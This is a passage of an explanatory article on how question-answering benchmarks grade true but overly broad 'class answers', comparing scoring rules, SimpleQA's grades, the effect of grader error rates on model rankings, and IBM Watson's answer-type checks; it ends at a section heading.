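# Answer-type mismatch in question-answering and agent benchmarks

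## What a class answer is and why a grader may reject it

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers, which researchers use to measure how often a language model answers correctly. Many benchmarks store only one answer per question, which causes problems when a model's reply is true but broader than that answer. For example, a question might show a photograph of a small grey bird with yellow patches on its wings and ask, "Which species is in this photograph?" The stored answer, called the reference answer, is "golden-winged warbler". The reply "warbler" is true of the bird but doesn't name the species, and many graders will mark it wrong. A grader compares the reply with the reference answer, and can be a string-matching rule, a program, a person or another language model (an LLM judge).

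Here are six replies to that item.

| Response | How it relates to the golden-winged warbler | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| "golden-winged warbler" | The standard English name of the species | Canonical name |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | The scientific name of the same species | Alias |
| "warbler" | A group that includes the species | Class answer |
| "bird" | A far larger group that includes every warbler | Class answer, broader still |
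| "blue-winged warbler" | A different species in the same genus | Wrong answer of the right type |
| "a forest" | Perhaps the bird's surroundings, but not an organism | Wrong-type answer |

When a question asks for a species, the replies "warbler", "bird" and "a forest" are all answer-type mismatches. "Blue-winged warbler" is not a mismatch, because it names a species, though the wrong one. It is still a wrong answer even though the bird is closely related to the correct species and interbreeds with it.

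The crudest grader, exact match, accepts a reply only if it is the same string as the reference answer, so it would pass "golden-winged warbler" and fail the other five. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* that, for a picture of a warbler, this rule treats "Turdidae" (the thrush family) and "Fungi" as equally bad. Some numerical scores do distinguish between such replies.

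Rejecting the scientific name is a different mistake, since it identifies exactly the right species. This is a false rejection, in which the grader marks wrong an answer that the intended standard would accept. Rayeed and colleagues nearly built thousands of false rejections into their benchmark. Its source records had Swedish, Danish and Norwegian names in the common-name field, so a correct English name would have scored zero if they had not converted the labels to English. They also accept any recognised synonym, so *Felis concolor* counts for a cougar whose key reads *Puma concolor*. False rejections also happen with people's names. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes a question about the young newspaper writer whose riverboat article grew into *Life on the Mississippi*. The stored answer is "Mark Twain", and most automatic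 graders would reject "Samuel Clemens".

### Entities, classes and types

*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases (structured collections of facts about things and how they relate), defines an entity as "any abstract or concrete object of fiction or reality". A class is a named set of entities that share a trait, and an instance is a member of that set. Bob Dylan is an instance of both the class of singers and the class of guitarists. Biologists also use "class" for one taxonomic rank, to which Aves (the birds) belongs, but the word has its wider meaning here.

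Species fit this scheme awkwardly. The bird in the photograph is an instance of the golden-winged warbler, so the species is a class, but it is also the answer the benchmark requires. In the survey's account, whoever designs a knowledge base decides whether something is an entity or a class. Pancreatic cancer is an entity in a knowledge base about diseases but could be a class in one that tracks each patient's tumour. A class answer is therefore always relative to a target, because it names a category that the target belongs to. If the question were "Which family does this bird belong to?", the target would be "New World warblers" and the class answer would be "bird".

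This flexibility causes practical trouble in Wikidata, a large knowledge base that volunteers edit. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) counts about 4 million entries that are instances of "group or class of organisms", so an entry with its own page and identifier can be a class. Editors often disagree about which relation applies. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found nearly half a million cases in which editors had replaced "instance of" with "subclass of" or the reverse. For example, they changed the laboratory centrifuge from an instance of laboratory equipment to a subclass of it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) still describes the confusion as pervasive. Benchmarks that take answers or categories from Wikidata can inherit this confusion.

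A name can also go from meaning one species to meaning a group of species after someone has written the answer key. eBird (2025), an online database of bird sightings, split the yellow warbler into two species in its yearly update, and the American Ornithological Society passed a proposal in 2026 to do the same. If a key written before the split lists "yellow warbler" as a species, that name may now refer to two species.

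The answer type is the kind of thing a question asks for, such as a city, a species or a date. A type cue is the word or phrase that signals the answer type, such as "species" in the warbler item or "breed" in "Which breed is this?" Words such as "who" and "when" are looser cues. Granularity is how specific an answer is. For example, "1961" and "4 August 1961" are both dates, but the second is more specific.

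An answer that is too coarse can also be the wrong type. "Bird" is a coarse answer of an acceptable type to "What is this?", but it is the wrong type if the question asks for a species, because birds are not a species. The narrower the cue, the more often a broad answer counts as a type mismatch.

### Entity linking and the demand for one identity

Part of the strictness resembles entity linking, an older task in language processing that maps a mention, a piece of text that refers to something, to one entry in a knowledge base. The word "Hamlet" might refer to the prince, to his father the king, to the play or to a castle, and a linking system has to choose. *Entity Linking Meets Deep Learning* (2021) formally defines the task as mapping each mention *m*ᵢ in a document to its "gold mapping entity" *e*ᵢ in a knowledge base's set of entities *E*. A typical system looks up candidate entries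 by name, ranks them using the context, and then returns a special label, NIL, if it decides that the mention has no entry.

*Entities of Interest* (2021) describes the target, such as a Wikipedia page, as the canonical entry for the entity, and traces much of the field's interest to a shared task that the Text Analysis Conference introduced in 2009. In such a task, if the right entry is the golden-winged warbler, a link to the page on warblers is wrong, even though the bird is a warbler.

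Question-answering benchmarks inherited this demand for a single identity. The advantage is that when each question has one target, a program can grade thousands of replies without judging what is true. The Open-domain Visual Entity benchmark (OVEN) is one example. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how OVEN combines several image collections, links the pictured things to Wikipedia identifiers and pairs them with questions in ordinary language.

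This doesn't transfer fully to question answering, because in entity linking the document's writer has already settled the level of detail. If the text reads "warbler", the page on warblers is the correct link. In question answering, the model has to choose the level, with only the question as a guide. A benchmark that accepts only one string also tests knowledge of both the answer and its canonical name, and a wrong mark doesn't show which was missing. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger list knowing the canonical name among the separate abilities that answering a question can require, alongside finding where the answer is mentioned and realising when to abstain.

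### Four causes of a class answer

The reply "warbler" can arise in at least four ways, and the word itself looks the same in all of them.

The model may not know the species. It may reliably tell warblers from sparrows but not one warbler from another. This is fairly common in biology. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 openly available models to place organisms at each taxonomic rank, accuracy fell from 0.72 for the phylum to 0.12 for the scientific name. A model that fails to produce a name may still know it well enough to pick it from a list, so Rayeed and colleagues asked for each organism's common name twice, once as an open question and once with four options.

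The model may instead know the species, or have a good guess, and hedge. "Bird" is true whenever "warbler" is true, and "warbler" is true whenever "golden-winged warbler" is, so a more general answer can only lower the risk of a false statement. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues give direct reason to take this possibility seriously, since several of their models changed how specific their answers were when the prompt asked for a specific name.

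A model can also give a class answer because it misread the type cue, not because it was being cautious. If it treats "Which species is in this photograph?" as "What is in this photograph?", then "a warbler" and "a forest" are both sensible answers, but the first is a class answer and the second is the wrong type. Quiz players make this error too. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025), which set out how judges should rule in quiz competitions, use a question that begins "This U.S. president gave his name to an 1823 'doctrine'". The answer is James Monroe, and the guidelines note that "Monroe doctrine" is the wrong type of answer because a doctrine is not a president.

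In the remaining case, the question is at fault because it doesn't make the required level clear. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" can be answered correctly with a city, a country or a continent, and the wording doesn't indicate which is wanted. Some items have a worse problem, which is that the reference answer is of the wrong type. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a paper on judging whether short answers are correct, lists the question "When does Pam find Jim dead?" with the reference answer "In a bathtub while in Paris". The question asks for a time, but the reply "Paris, France" is marked down as not specific enough because the reference answer is a more precise place.

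Quiz writers have conventions to prevent this. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger report that quiz style guides require writers to state the answer type clearly and early, with notes such as "month and year required" where the level of detail could be unclear. They recommend that benchmark builders do the same or list every answer they will accept.

Human quizzes can also resolve some of these cases after the reply. Under the rules of NAQT (National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which supplies questions for school and college competitions), a moderator who hears a compatible but overly general answer may ask for "more information, please". If the question describes the main target of the Blitz and the player answers "United Kingdom", the moderator can prompt, and the player has three more seconds to say "London". This usually separates players who knew the city from those who didn't. The moderator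 normally may not say what sort of information is missing, and some answers are too vague to earn a prompt, such as "Northern Hemisphere" for the home region of a particular people. Benchmarks often leave out this second chance. Rayeed and colleagues, for example, allow one attempt per item, so a model that hedged can get the same mark as one that could not have answered.

Search agents leave more evidence of why they gave a class answer. A search agent is a language model that answers a question through repeated searches, page visits and other tool calls, and its trajectory is the record of those steps. Suppose an agent answers "warbler". If its trajectory includes a page that identifies the bird as a golden-winged warbler, the agent retrieved the specific name but didn't give it. If every page it opened covered warblers in general, the search didn't find the name. The trajectory doesn't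 settle every case, because the model may have overlooked a name on a page it opened, but it narrows the possibilities, which the final answer alone can't do.

### Inflated and deflated scores

A grader can make a score too high by accepting "warbler" or too low by rejecting it, depending on what the test is for.

If a model is shown 100 photographs of birds and names the species in 40, gives a true but broader class such as "warbler" in 30, and is wrong in the other 30, a strict grader will score the replies at 40% and a lenient one will score the same replies at 70%. If the test is meant to measure how well the model names species, the lenient score is 30 points too high, and each accepted "warbler" is a false acceptance, an answer the grader passed but the intended standard would reject. If the test is meant to measure whether the model knows anything true about the bird, the strict score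 is 30 points too low, and each rejected "warbler" is a false rejection.

Both standards have uses. A survey that counts golden-winged warblers can't use the answer "warbler". But Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tuned prompts for a bird classifier that was supposed to give a less specific answer when uncertain, and for that purpose a correct "warbler" is better than a wrong species name.

Experienced judges accept some answers that are broader than the reference and reject others, so logic alone doesn't set their standard. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a contestant answered "endoscope" for a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon uses to look inside a patient. The expected answer was "laparoscope", a particular kind of endoscope. The answer was first ruled wrong, but a panel later accepted it, as Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recount. Li and colleagues also count "endoscope" as correct, but in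 the same list of rulings, "a rock" is rejected for "a boulder" because a rock can be any size. NAQT accepts "Drosophila", a genus of flies, for the species *Drosophila melanogaster* because people commonly use the name that way, but it rejects "Homo" for *Homo habilis*.

These rulings depend largely on custom, context and what the question writer intended. In Li and colleagues' Eiffel Tower example, "Europe" is incorrect if the reference answer is "France" but acceptable if "Europe" was the intended answer. But a reference answer only partly records the writer's intention. "France" shows that the writer had a country in mind, but not whether they would have rejected "Paris". When a benchmark doesn't state its standard, comparing a strict grader with a lenient one can still show how much the score depends on class answers, but not which score is wrong.

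## How scoring rules treat an answer that is too broad

Benchmarks grade short answers with a handful of standard rules, and "warbler" gets different scores depending on the rule. The table shows how five of these rules score the six replies to the golden-winged warbler question. The fifth rule uses a tree of categories and gives two numbers.

| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Alias list | Identifier match | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
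|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "golden-winged warbler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "warbler" | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "bird" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "blue-winged warbler" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "a forest" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Comparing the words

Exact match compares two strings after a light clean-up, or normalisation. The usual version puts both strings in lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and closes up extra spaces. If N(x) is the cleaned form of x, the rule is:

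exact match = 1 if N(reply) = N(reference), and 0 otherwise

Besides class answers, exact match fails many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. In *CFMatch*, an earlier paper by the PEDANTS team, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) marked 1,688 replies by hand and examined 102 that people accepted but exact match failed. Typical pairs were "12 PM" and "12 noon", or "Mount Everest" and "Mt. Everest". The paper does not count class answers separately.

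Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or tokens:

precision = shared tokens / tokens in the reply

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Normalisation deletes the hyphen in the reference answer, "golden-winged warbler", leaving two tokens, "goldenwinged" and "warbler". The reply "warbler" matches one of them, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. "Blue-winged warbler" also matches one token but contains two, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. "Bird" matches neither token and scores 0, so token F1 ranks the wrong species above an answer that is true but too broad.

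The 0.67 for "warbler" depends on the species' name containing the name of its group. If the photograph showed an American robin, which is a thrush, the reply "thrush" would get 0. The scores also depend on how the program handles hyphens. If it replaces them with spaces instead of deleting them, the reference becomes three tokens. "Warbler" then drops to 0.5 and "blue-winged warbler" rises to 0.67, so the wrong species scores higher than the class answer.

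Token F1 also lowers the score of replies with extra detail. Li and colleagues give the example of a question asking which New Jersey county has a certain aviation museum. The reference is "Bergen" and the reply is "Bergen county, New Jersey". Only one of the reply's four tokens is in the reference, so this correct answer has an F1 of 0.4, which is lower than the F1 of the incorrect warbler answer.

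Some benchmarks average F1 over all questions. Marking each answer right or wrong requires a threshold, and there is no agreed value. In *CFMatch*, Li and colleagues tried three thresholds on their hand-marked replies. A threshold of 0.3 produced 303 disagreements with the human marks, 0.5 produced 51, and 0.7 produced 100. For the warbler question, 0.3 passes both "warbler" and "blue-winged warbler", and 0.7 fails both. A threshold of 0.6 happens to pass the class answer, "warbler", and fail the wrong species, "blue-winged warbler".

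No F1 threshold works for every question, because a correct answer and an incorrect one can have the same F1. Li and colleagues count "Joseph Biden" as correct when the reference is "Joe Biden", although its F1 is only 0.5. They count "2021" as incorrect when the reference is "Jan 20, 2021", because the question asked when Biden became president and the reference is a full date. That answer also has an F1 of 0.5, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3.

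### Comparing names and identifiers

An alias list fixes the scientific-name problem. The benchmark stores a set of names for each target, and the rule becomes:

alias match = 1 if N(reply) equals N(name) for any name on the list, and 0 otherwise

"Vermivora chrysoptera" now passes. "Warbler" still fails, because it isn't another name for the species. A benchmark author could add it to the list anyway, but the list would then mix names for the target with broader answers the author is willing to accept.

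In the answer lines that NAQT prints for quiz moderators, "or" introduces a fully equivalent answer, and "accept" introduces one that isn't equivalent but that the question's wording allows. A moderator can also prompt for more instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, an option that a plain alias list can't represent. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger reproduce a line by the quiz writer Robert Chu for the answer "potential energy". Under it, the moderator accepts narrower kinds, such as electrical potential energy, prompts for more if the player gives the broader answer "energy", and rejects "potential" outright.

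Identifier match compares entries in a knowledge base instead of strings. A program links the reply to an entry, as in entity linking, and checks the entry's identifier:

identifier match = 1 if ID(reply) = ID(reference), and 0 otherwise

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend linking answers to a knowledge base with several names per entry, as an alternative to writing out every acceptable answer by hand. A grader that does this accepts both the English and scientific names of the golden-winged warbler, because they lead to the same entry. It still rejects broader answers such as "warbler" and "bird", because those have their own entries.

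The linking step can also cause a correct answer to be rejected, if the program matches a rare name to the wrong entry. A linker that reads the question along with the reply might instead be too lenient. It could take "the warbler" to mean the particular warbler in the question and return that species' identifier, which would give full marks to an answer that names only a class.

### Partial credit from a tree of categories

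Hierarchical precision and recall use the same arithmetic as token F1 but count categories instead of words. Let A(x) be the set containing x and every category above it in the tree. Then:

hierarchical precision = number of categories in both A(reply) and A(reference) / number in A(reply)

hierarchical recall = number of categories in both A(reply) and A(reference) / number in A(reference)

If the reference answer is "golden-winged warbler", its set has three categories: bird, warbler and golden-winged warbler. The answer "warbler" has two categories, itself and "bird". Both are in the reference's set, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. "Bird" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. "Blue-winged warbler" has three categories and shares two with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 2/3.

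A true class answer always has a precision of 1, because everything above it in the tree is also above the target, but its recall falls as it gets broader. A wrong species has a precision below 1. Precision and recall together therefore distinguish a broad answer from a false one, which no other rule in the table does. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use measures of this kind for image models. GRANOLA's weighted score for text answers and SpeciaRL's specificity scale for image answers also treat broad answers differently from wrong ones.

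Much of this is lost if a benchmark combines the two numbers into one. Their harmonic mean is 0.8 for "warbler", 0.67 for "blue-winged warbler" and 0.5 for "bird", so the wrong species scores higher than "bird", which is true. The order also depends on the tree. Both warblers belong to the genus *Vermivora*, and if the tree includes the genus, the reference's set grows to four categories. "Warbler" then has a recall of 1/2 and a harmonic mean of 0.67. The wrong species shares three of its four categories with the reference and gets 0.75, so it now scores higher than "warbler" too. A benchmark that uses these scores should publish the tree and both numbers.

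### How much precision the question asks for

All the formulas so far compare the reply with the reference without using the question. This is a serious gap, because an answer such as "1945" can be complete for one question but too vague for another.

In PEDANTS, Li and colleagues adapt rules from NAQT, *Jeopardy!* and a research competition on question answering. Their specificity rule requires a reply to be specific enough in the context of the question. Under this rule, "Europe" is right in their Eiffel Tower example only if it was the intended answer. A reply may give less detail than the reference if it keeps the essential information, and it may give more if the extra detail contradicts nothing. So "Alexander Fleming" passes when the reference is "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming", but "The Late Show" fails for "The Late Late Show with James Corden".

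The required level of detail in a date can come from the question or from the reference answer. In *CFMatch*, Li and colleagues accept "1945" against the reference "Sep 2, 1945" because the question was "What year did World War II end?" In the Biden example, the question only used the word "when", and the requirement for a full date came from the reference. Rejecting a year there is consistent with the rule, but the person or model answering could not have known that a year wouldn't be enough.

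To apply the rules automatically, Li and colleagues trained a small program that first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies. It then combines those predictions with the words themselves and the token precision, recall and F1 to reach a verdict. They trained it on 9,090 existing examples and 3,989 that GPT-4 had generated from the rules. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in about 90% of the cases involving aliases but only 75% of those involving numbers and dates. Of 30 errors that the researchers examined, over 80% came from date formats, such as "02/2018" for "Feb, 2018", rather than from differences in granularity.

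A simpler remedy is to state the required precision in the question, as quiz writers do. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger note that writers do this for dates and for other compound answers, such as a party together with its country.

NAQT's *Gameplay Rules* (2025) require a reply to be both accurate, meaning compatible with the clues, and precise, meaning unambiguous. If the expected answer is "golden-winged warbler", then "warbler" is accurate but not precise, so the moderator can prompt the player for a more specific answer. The moderator can prompt more than once, provided each new reply shows further correct knowledge. A player could in principle go from "bird" to "warbler" to "golden-winged warbler" and still earn the points.

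A benchmark is more like Buzzword, NAQT's online quiz, in which players type their answers and get only one try. NAQT's *Official Rules* (2022) for Buzzword replace the prompt with an on-screen instruction, such as "Name and regnal number or nickname required". With few exceptions, a reply that ignores the instruction is marked wrong, even if it is true. A benchmark could do the same for the photograph by adding "species required". This would rule out an unclear question as the cause of the reply "warbler", though several other possible causes would remain.

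### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), presented SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They followed much the same advice as the quiz writers. A question had to specify "which city" or "which company" rather than ask "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", and "what year" or "what date" rather than "when".

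An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and then chooses one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the reply doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

By these definitions, "warbler" is "not attempted" because it doesn't contain the full answer, "golden-winged warbler", but is compatible with it. The label is odd for a reply that was plainly an attempt, but the definition is clear enough.

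The instructions to the judge are less clear because they contain no example of a class answer, and the closest examples support different grades. For a paper with 120,000 citations, the reply "more than 50k" is "not attempted" because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The reply "bird" is similarly true but far too loose. For the names of Barack Obama's children, the bare reply "Malia." is "incorrect", but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter is "not attempted". "Malia." contradicts the reference only if the judge reads it as a complete list. A judge that follows this example might mark a bare "warbler" as "incorrect" and "some kind of warbler, I'm not sure which" as "not attempted".

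The benchmark's quality check adds to the doubt. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers reviewed these and agreed that 41 were incorrect, including seven that were incomplete, such as an answer that gave only the year when the question asked for the month and year. They therefore counted as incorrect a kind of answer that their definitions would put under "not attempted". People also sometimes answer too broadly even when the question states the level of detail, though this happened in only 0.7% of cases here.

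Related documents only partly settle the matter. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the announcement of the benchmark, gives the same three definitions, but its only examples of "not attempted" are replies that give no name at all. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) has essentially the same definitions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) explicitly counts a reply that only partially gives the reference answer as "not attempted", so "warbler" is more likely to fall into that category under its definitions.

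The choice of grade affects the headline number. If *c* is the number of correct replies, *i* the number incorrect and *n* the number not attempted, SimpleQA has two basic measures:

overall correct = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)

correct given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The F-score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 class answers.

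| How the grader counts the 30 class answers | Overall correct | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Not attempted | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If graders mark the class answers as incorrect, F is 80 / (80 + 120), or 0.40. If they mark them as not attempted, F is 80 / (80 + 60 + 30), or 0.47. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the grading instructions.

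The difference can be larger under another score that Wei and colleagues discuss, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and a fixed penalty for an incorrect answer. If the penalty is 1 point, the model averages −0.20 per question when its class answers are graded as incorrect and +0.10 when they are graded as not attempted. This score is meant to penalize false statements, so the result depends heavily on whether the grader counts a true but vague reply as false.

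These rules also affect whether a model scores higher by hedging or by guessing. A guess can raise the F-score even when the model is less than 50% sure, which is the threshold Wei and colleagues give in their warning about guessing. Replacing a "not attempted" with a guess that has probability *q* of being right adds 2*q* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so the F-score rises if *q* is greater than F/2. For the model in the example, with an F-score of 0.47, the break-even point is about 24%. If it replaced its 30 class answers with guesses at the species and got eight right, its F-score would rise from 0.47 to 0.48 despite 22 more false statements. If the grader counts class answers as incorrect, replacing one with a guess raises the expected F-score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

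In its run of *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, Epoch AI tells each model in the prompt that there is no penalty for being wrong and asks for its single best guess. A model that follows the prompt should name a species instead of answering "warbler", so the number of class answers may differ considerably with and without such a prompt.

The original results put an upper limit on how many class answers were graded "not attempted". Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o left only 1.0% of questions unattempted, so at most 1.0% of its replies were class answers with that grade. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the limit is 35.0%, which is loose because the table doesn't separate refusals from vague answers. GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.3 points on overall correct but only 3.4 points on the F-score, so the treatment of unattempted questions already affected the comparison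 considerably.

### How grading errors change measured accuracy

Under any scoring rule, a model's measured accuracy depends on three rates. Its true accuracy, *p*, is the share of its answers that the intended standard would accept. The false-rejection rate, *a*, is the share of those acceptable answers that the grader fails. The false-acceptance rate, *b*, is the share of unacceptable answers that the grader passes.

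The grader passes a share 1 − *a* of the acceptable answers, which contributes *p*(1 − *a*) to the score. It also passes a share *b* of the rest, which contributes (1 − *p*)*b*. Measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

*m* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

The formula covers all grading errors, not only those involving answers that name a class. Accepting "warbler" increases *b* if the test requires the species, and rejecting it increases *a* if the test allows any true description.

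Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers (*a* = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.05). A model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 64.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. The grader understates the stronger model's accuracy by 5.5 points and overstates the weaker model's by 2 points.

The reason is that a strong model gives the grader many correct answers to reject by mistake, and a weak model gives it many wrong answers to accept by mistake. Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the bias:

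*m* − *p* = *b* − *p*(*a* + *b*)

The grader's net error is zero when *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is one third in the example. Below that accuracy the grader inflates the score, and above it the grader deflates it. A perfect model is affected only by false rejections. It would score 90% here, and readers might attribute the missing 10 points to hard questions.

If *a* and *b* are the same for every model, the damage is limited. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.5. As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the order of the models doesn't change. A researcher who knows both rates can also recover the true accuracy:

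*p* = (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

### When the error rates differ between models

The two rates probably aren't the same for every model, because both depend on how a model words its answers and what kinds of mistakes it makes, as well as on the grader.

A small difference in *a*, the share of correct answers the grader rejects, can reverse a close ranking. Suppose Model A has a true accuracy of 70% and Model B has 68%, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from both (*b* = 0.05). Model A often adds detail or uses less common names, so the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers. Model B's wording is closer to the references, so the grader rejects only 4%. Model A's measured accuracy is then 64.5% and Model B's is 66.9%, which ranks the less accurate model first.

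Boyd-Graber and Börschinger examined results from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test on which a system called XLNet-123 beat the original XLNet by almost four points of token F1, 98 to 94. They inspected 100 questions that XLNet-123 had won. In 56 the two systems' answers were essentially identical, in seven the answer key had left out a correct alternative, and in five the question was bad, so about two-thirds of the wins were spurious. This shows that a scoring rule can give one model's correct answers less credit than another's. It doesn't show that the original XLNet was the better system, and the count covers all kinds of wording and answer-key problems, not specifically answers that are too broad.

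Hidden assumptions in the answer key can have the same effect. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a question about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics, where the key lists only the men's ice hockey wins in 1960 and 1980. A model that answers 1998, when the women's team won, gets no credit even though its answer fits a reasonable reading of the question. Models whose answers happen to match the key's assumptions will have a lower *a*.

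Class answers mainly threaten the assumption about *b*. A grader may be much more willing to pass a true but vague answer than a plainly false one. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the PEDANTS comparison, sometimes accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018", and treated "Central Germany" and "Western Europe" as equivalent, as Li and colleagues found. If a test requires the species, let *k* be the share of a model's replies that are class answers, *s* the rate at which the grader accepts them and *t* the rate at which it accepts other wrong answers. Then:

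*b* = [*ks* + (1 − *p* − *k*)*t*] / (1 − *p*)

Even if *s* and *t* are fixed properties of the grader, *b* changes with *k*, and *k* is a property of the model.

The table compares a cautious model, which often gives only the class, with a bold one, which usually guesses a species. Each answers 100 questions. The grader's only possible mistake is accepting class answers.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
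|---|---|---|
| Names the right species | 50 | 60 |
| Gives a class answer | 40 | 5 |
| Gives another wrong answer | 10 | 35 |
| Score if the grader rejects every class answer | 50% | 60% |
| Score if the grader accepts half of them | 70% | 62.5% |
| Score if the grader accepts all of them | 90% | 65% |

The bold model is better at naming species, but the cautious model scores higher once the grader accepts more than about 29% of class answers. A grader could easily accept half, for example by passing "warbler" and failing "bird". The false-acceptance rate would then be 0.40 (20 out of 50) for the cautious model and about 0.06 (2.5 out of 40) for the bold one.

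Correcting the scores with an average error rate doesn't help. Across both models, the grader accepts 22.5 of the 90 unacceptable answers, so the pooled *b* is 0.25. With that value and *a* at zero, the correction formula estimates accuracy at 60% for the cautious model and 50% for the bold one, which swaps their true accuracies.

For each dataset, Li and colleagues took every pair of models and checked whether a grader put the two in the same order as human judges did. PEDANTS ordered all the models correctly on four of the six datasets and got at least one pair wrong on the other two. The researchers don't report how many of the reversals involved class answers.

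Researchers can measure a judge's error rates by having people re-grade its decisions, but a single pair of rates isn't enough to compare models that hedge to different degrees. They would need to re-grade a sample of each model's answers separately. Alternatively, the grader could report class answers separately, so that readers can recompute the score under whichever standard they need.

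## Inferring the requested type from the question: the Watson experiments

A question-answering system can also check answer types itself before choosing a reply. IBM built such checks into Watson, which beat two of the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, and its researchers measured Watson's accuracy with and without them. Watson predates today's language models and worked very differently, but these experiments quantify how much a system gains from identifying the type of answer a question requires.

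### Finding the type word

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement describing something the player has to name. One clue describes "this maneuver", invented in the 1500s to speed up a game and involving two pieces of the same colour. The answer is castling. "Maneuver" is the lexical answer type, the word in the clue that names the kind of thing wanted. It is "lexical" because Watson kept the word as written and didn't map it to a fixed list of categories at this stage.

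Watson first looked for the clue's focus, the part that refers to the answer, which here is "this maneuver". The focus usually contains the type word. *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering* (Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues, 2011) describes how grammatical rules picked out both and a trained statistical model refined the choice. Watson gave each type word a confidence, which it used in all the later type scores.

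Finding the word in a clue that named the answer type was fairly easy. In *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012) report an F1 above 0.9 for this task on 20,000 clues. Interpreting the word was harder, because those clues contained about 5,000 different type words, more than half of which occurred fewer than three times. About one clue in eight introduced a new type word. One clue used the word "scarefest" for a horror film. In 15% of clues, there was no specific type word.

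The category title above a clue also hints at the answer type, but less reliably. A category called "U.S. Cities" could include a clue asking for a city's mayor or river, and a system that inferred the answer type from the title would wrongly look for a city. Watson therefore gave titles little weight, which contributed to its best-known mistake. Under the title "U.S. Cities", a clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago. Watson replied "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks indicating low confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

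David Ferrucci, who led the project, said afterwards that category names "only weakly suggest" the expected answer. If the clue itself had included "U.S. city", Watson would have given that type more weight, eWeek reported. Other facts made Toronto look plausible. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* mentions that there is a Toronto in Illinois and that the Canadian city has an American League baseball team.

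### Filtering by type or scoring it

Many earlier systems chose the answer type before looking for candidate answers, a design that Welty and colleagues call type-and-generate. The builders chose a set of types, such as countries, animals and foods, and a program labelled mentions of them in a large collection of text. When a question came in, the system mapped its type word to one of these labels and considered only phrases with that label.

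IBM started with this design because it already had a working version. Its labelling program could assign more than 100 types, but these covered less than half of the clues. Even for those types, the program found only about 70% of the mentions it should have, and the step that mapped type words to labels did about as well. A correct answer had to get through both steps, so the system could get at most about half of the covered clues right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

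The replacement generated candidates first and considered their types later. In the tests below, the correct answer was among Watson's top 500 candidates for 87% of clues. More than 100 methods then scored each candidate on matters such as dates, places and source reliability. One group of methods, called type coercion (TyCor), estimated whether a candidate could be the kind of thing the clue asked for. A model trained on about 3,000 questions with known answers weighted and combined all the scores, so a candidate with a bad type score could still win if the other evidence was strong enough.

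### How TyCor checked a candidate

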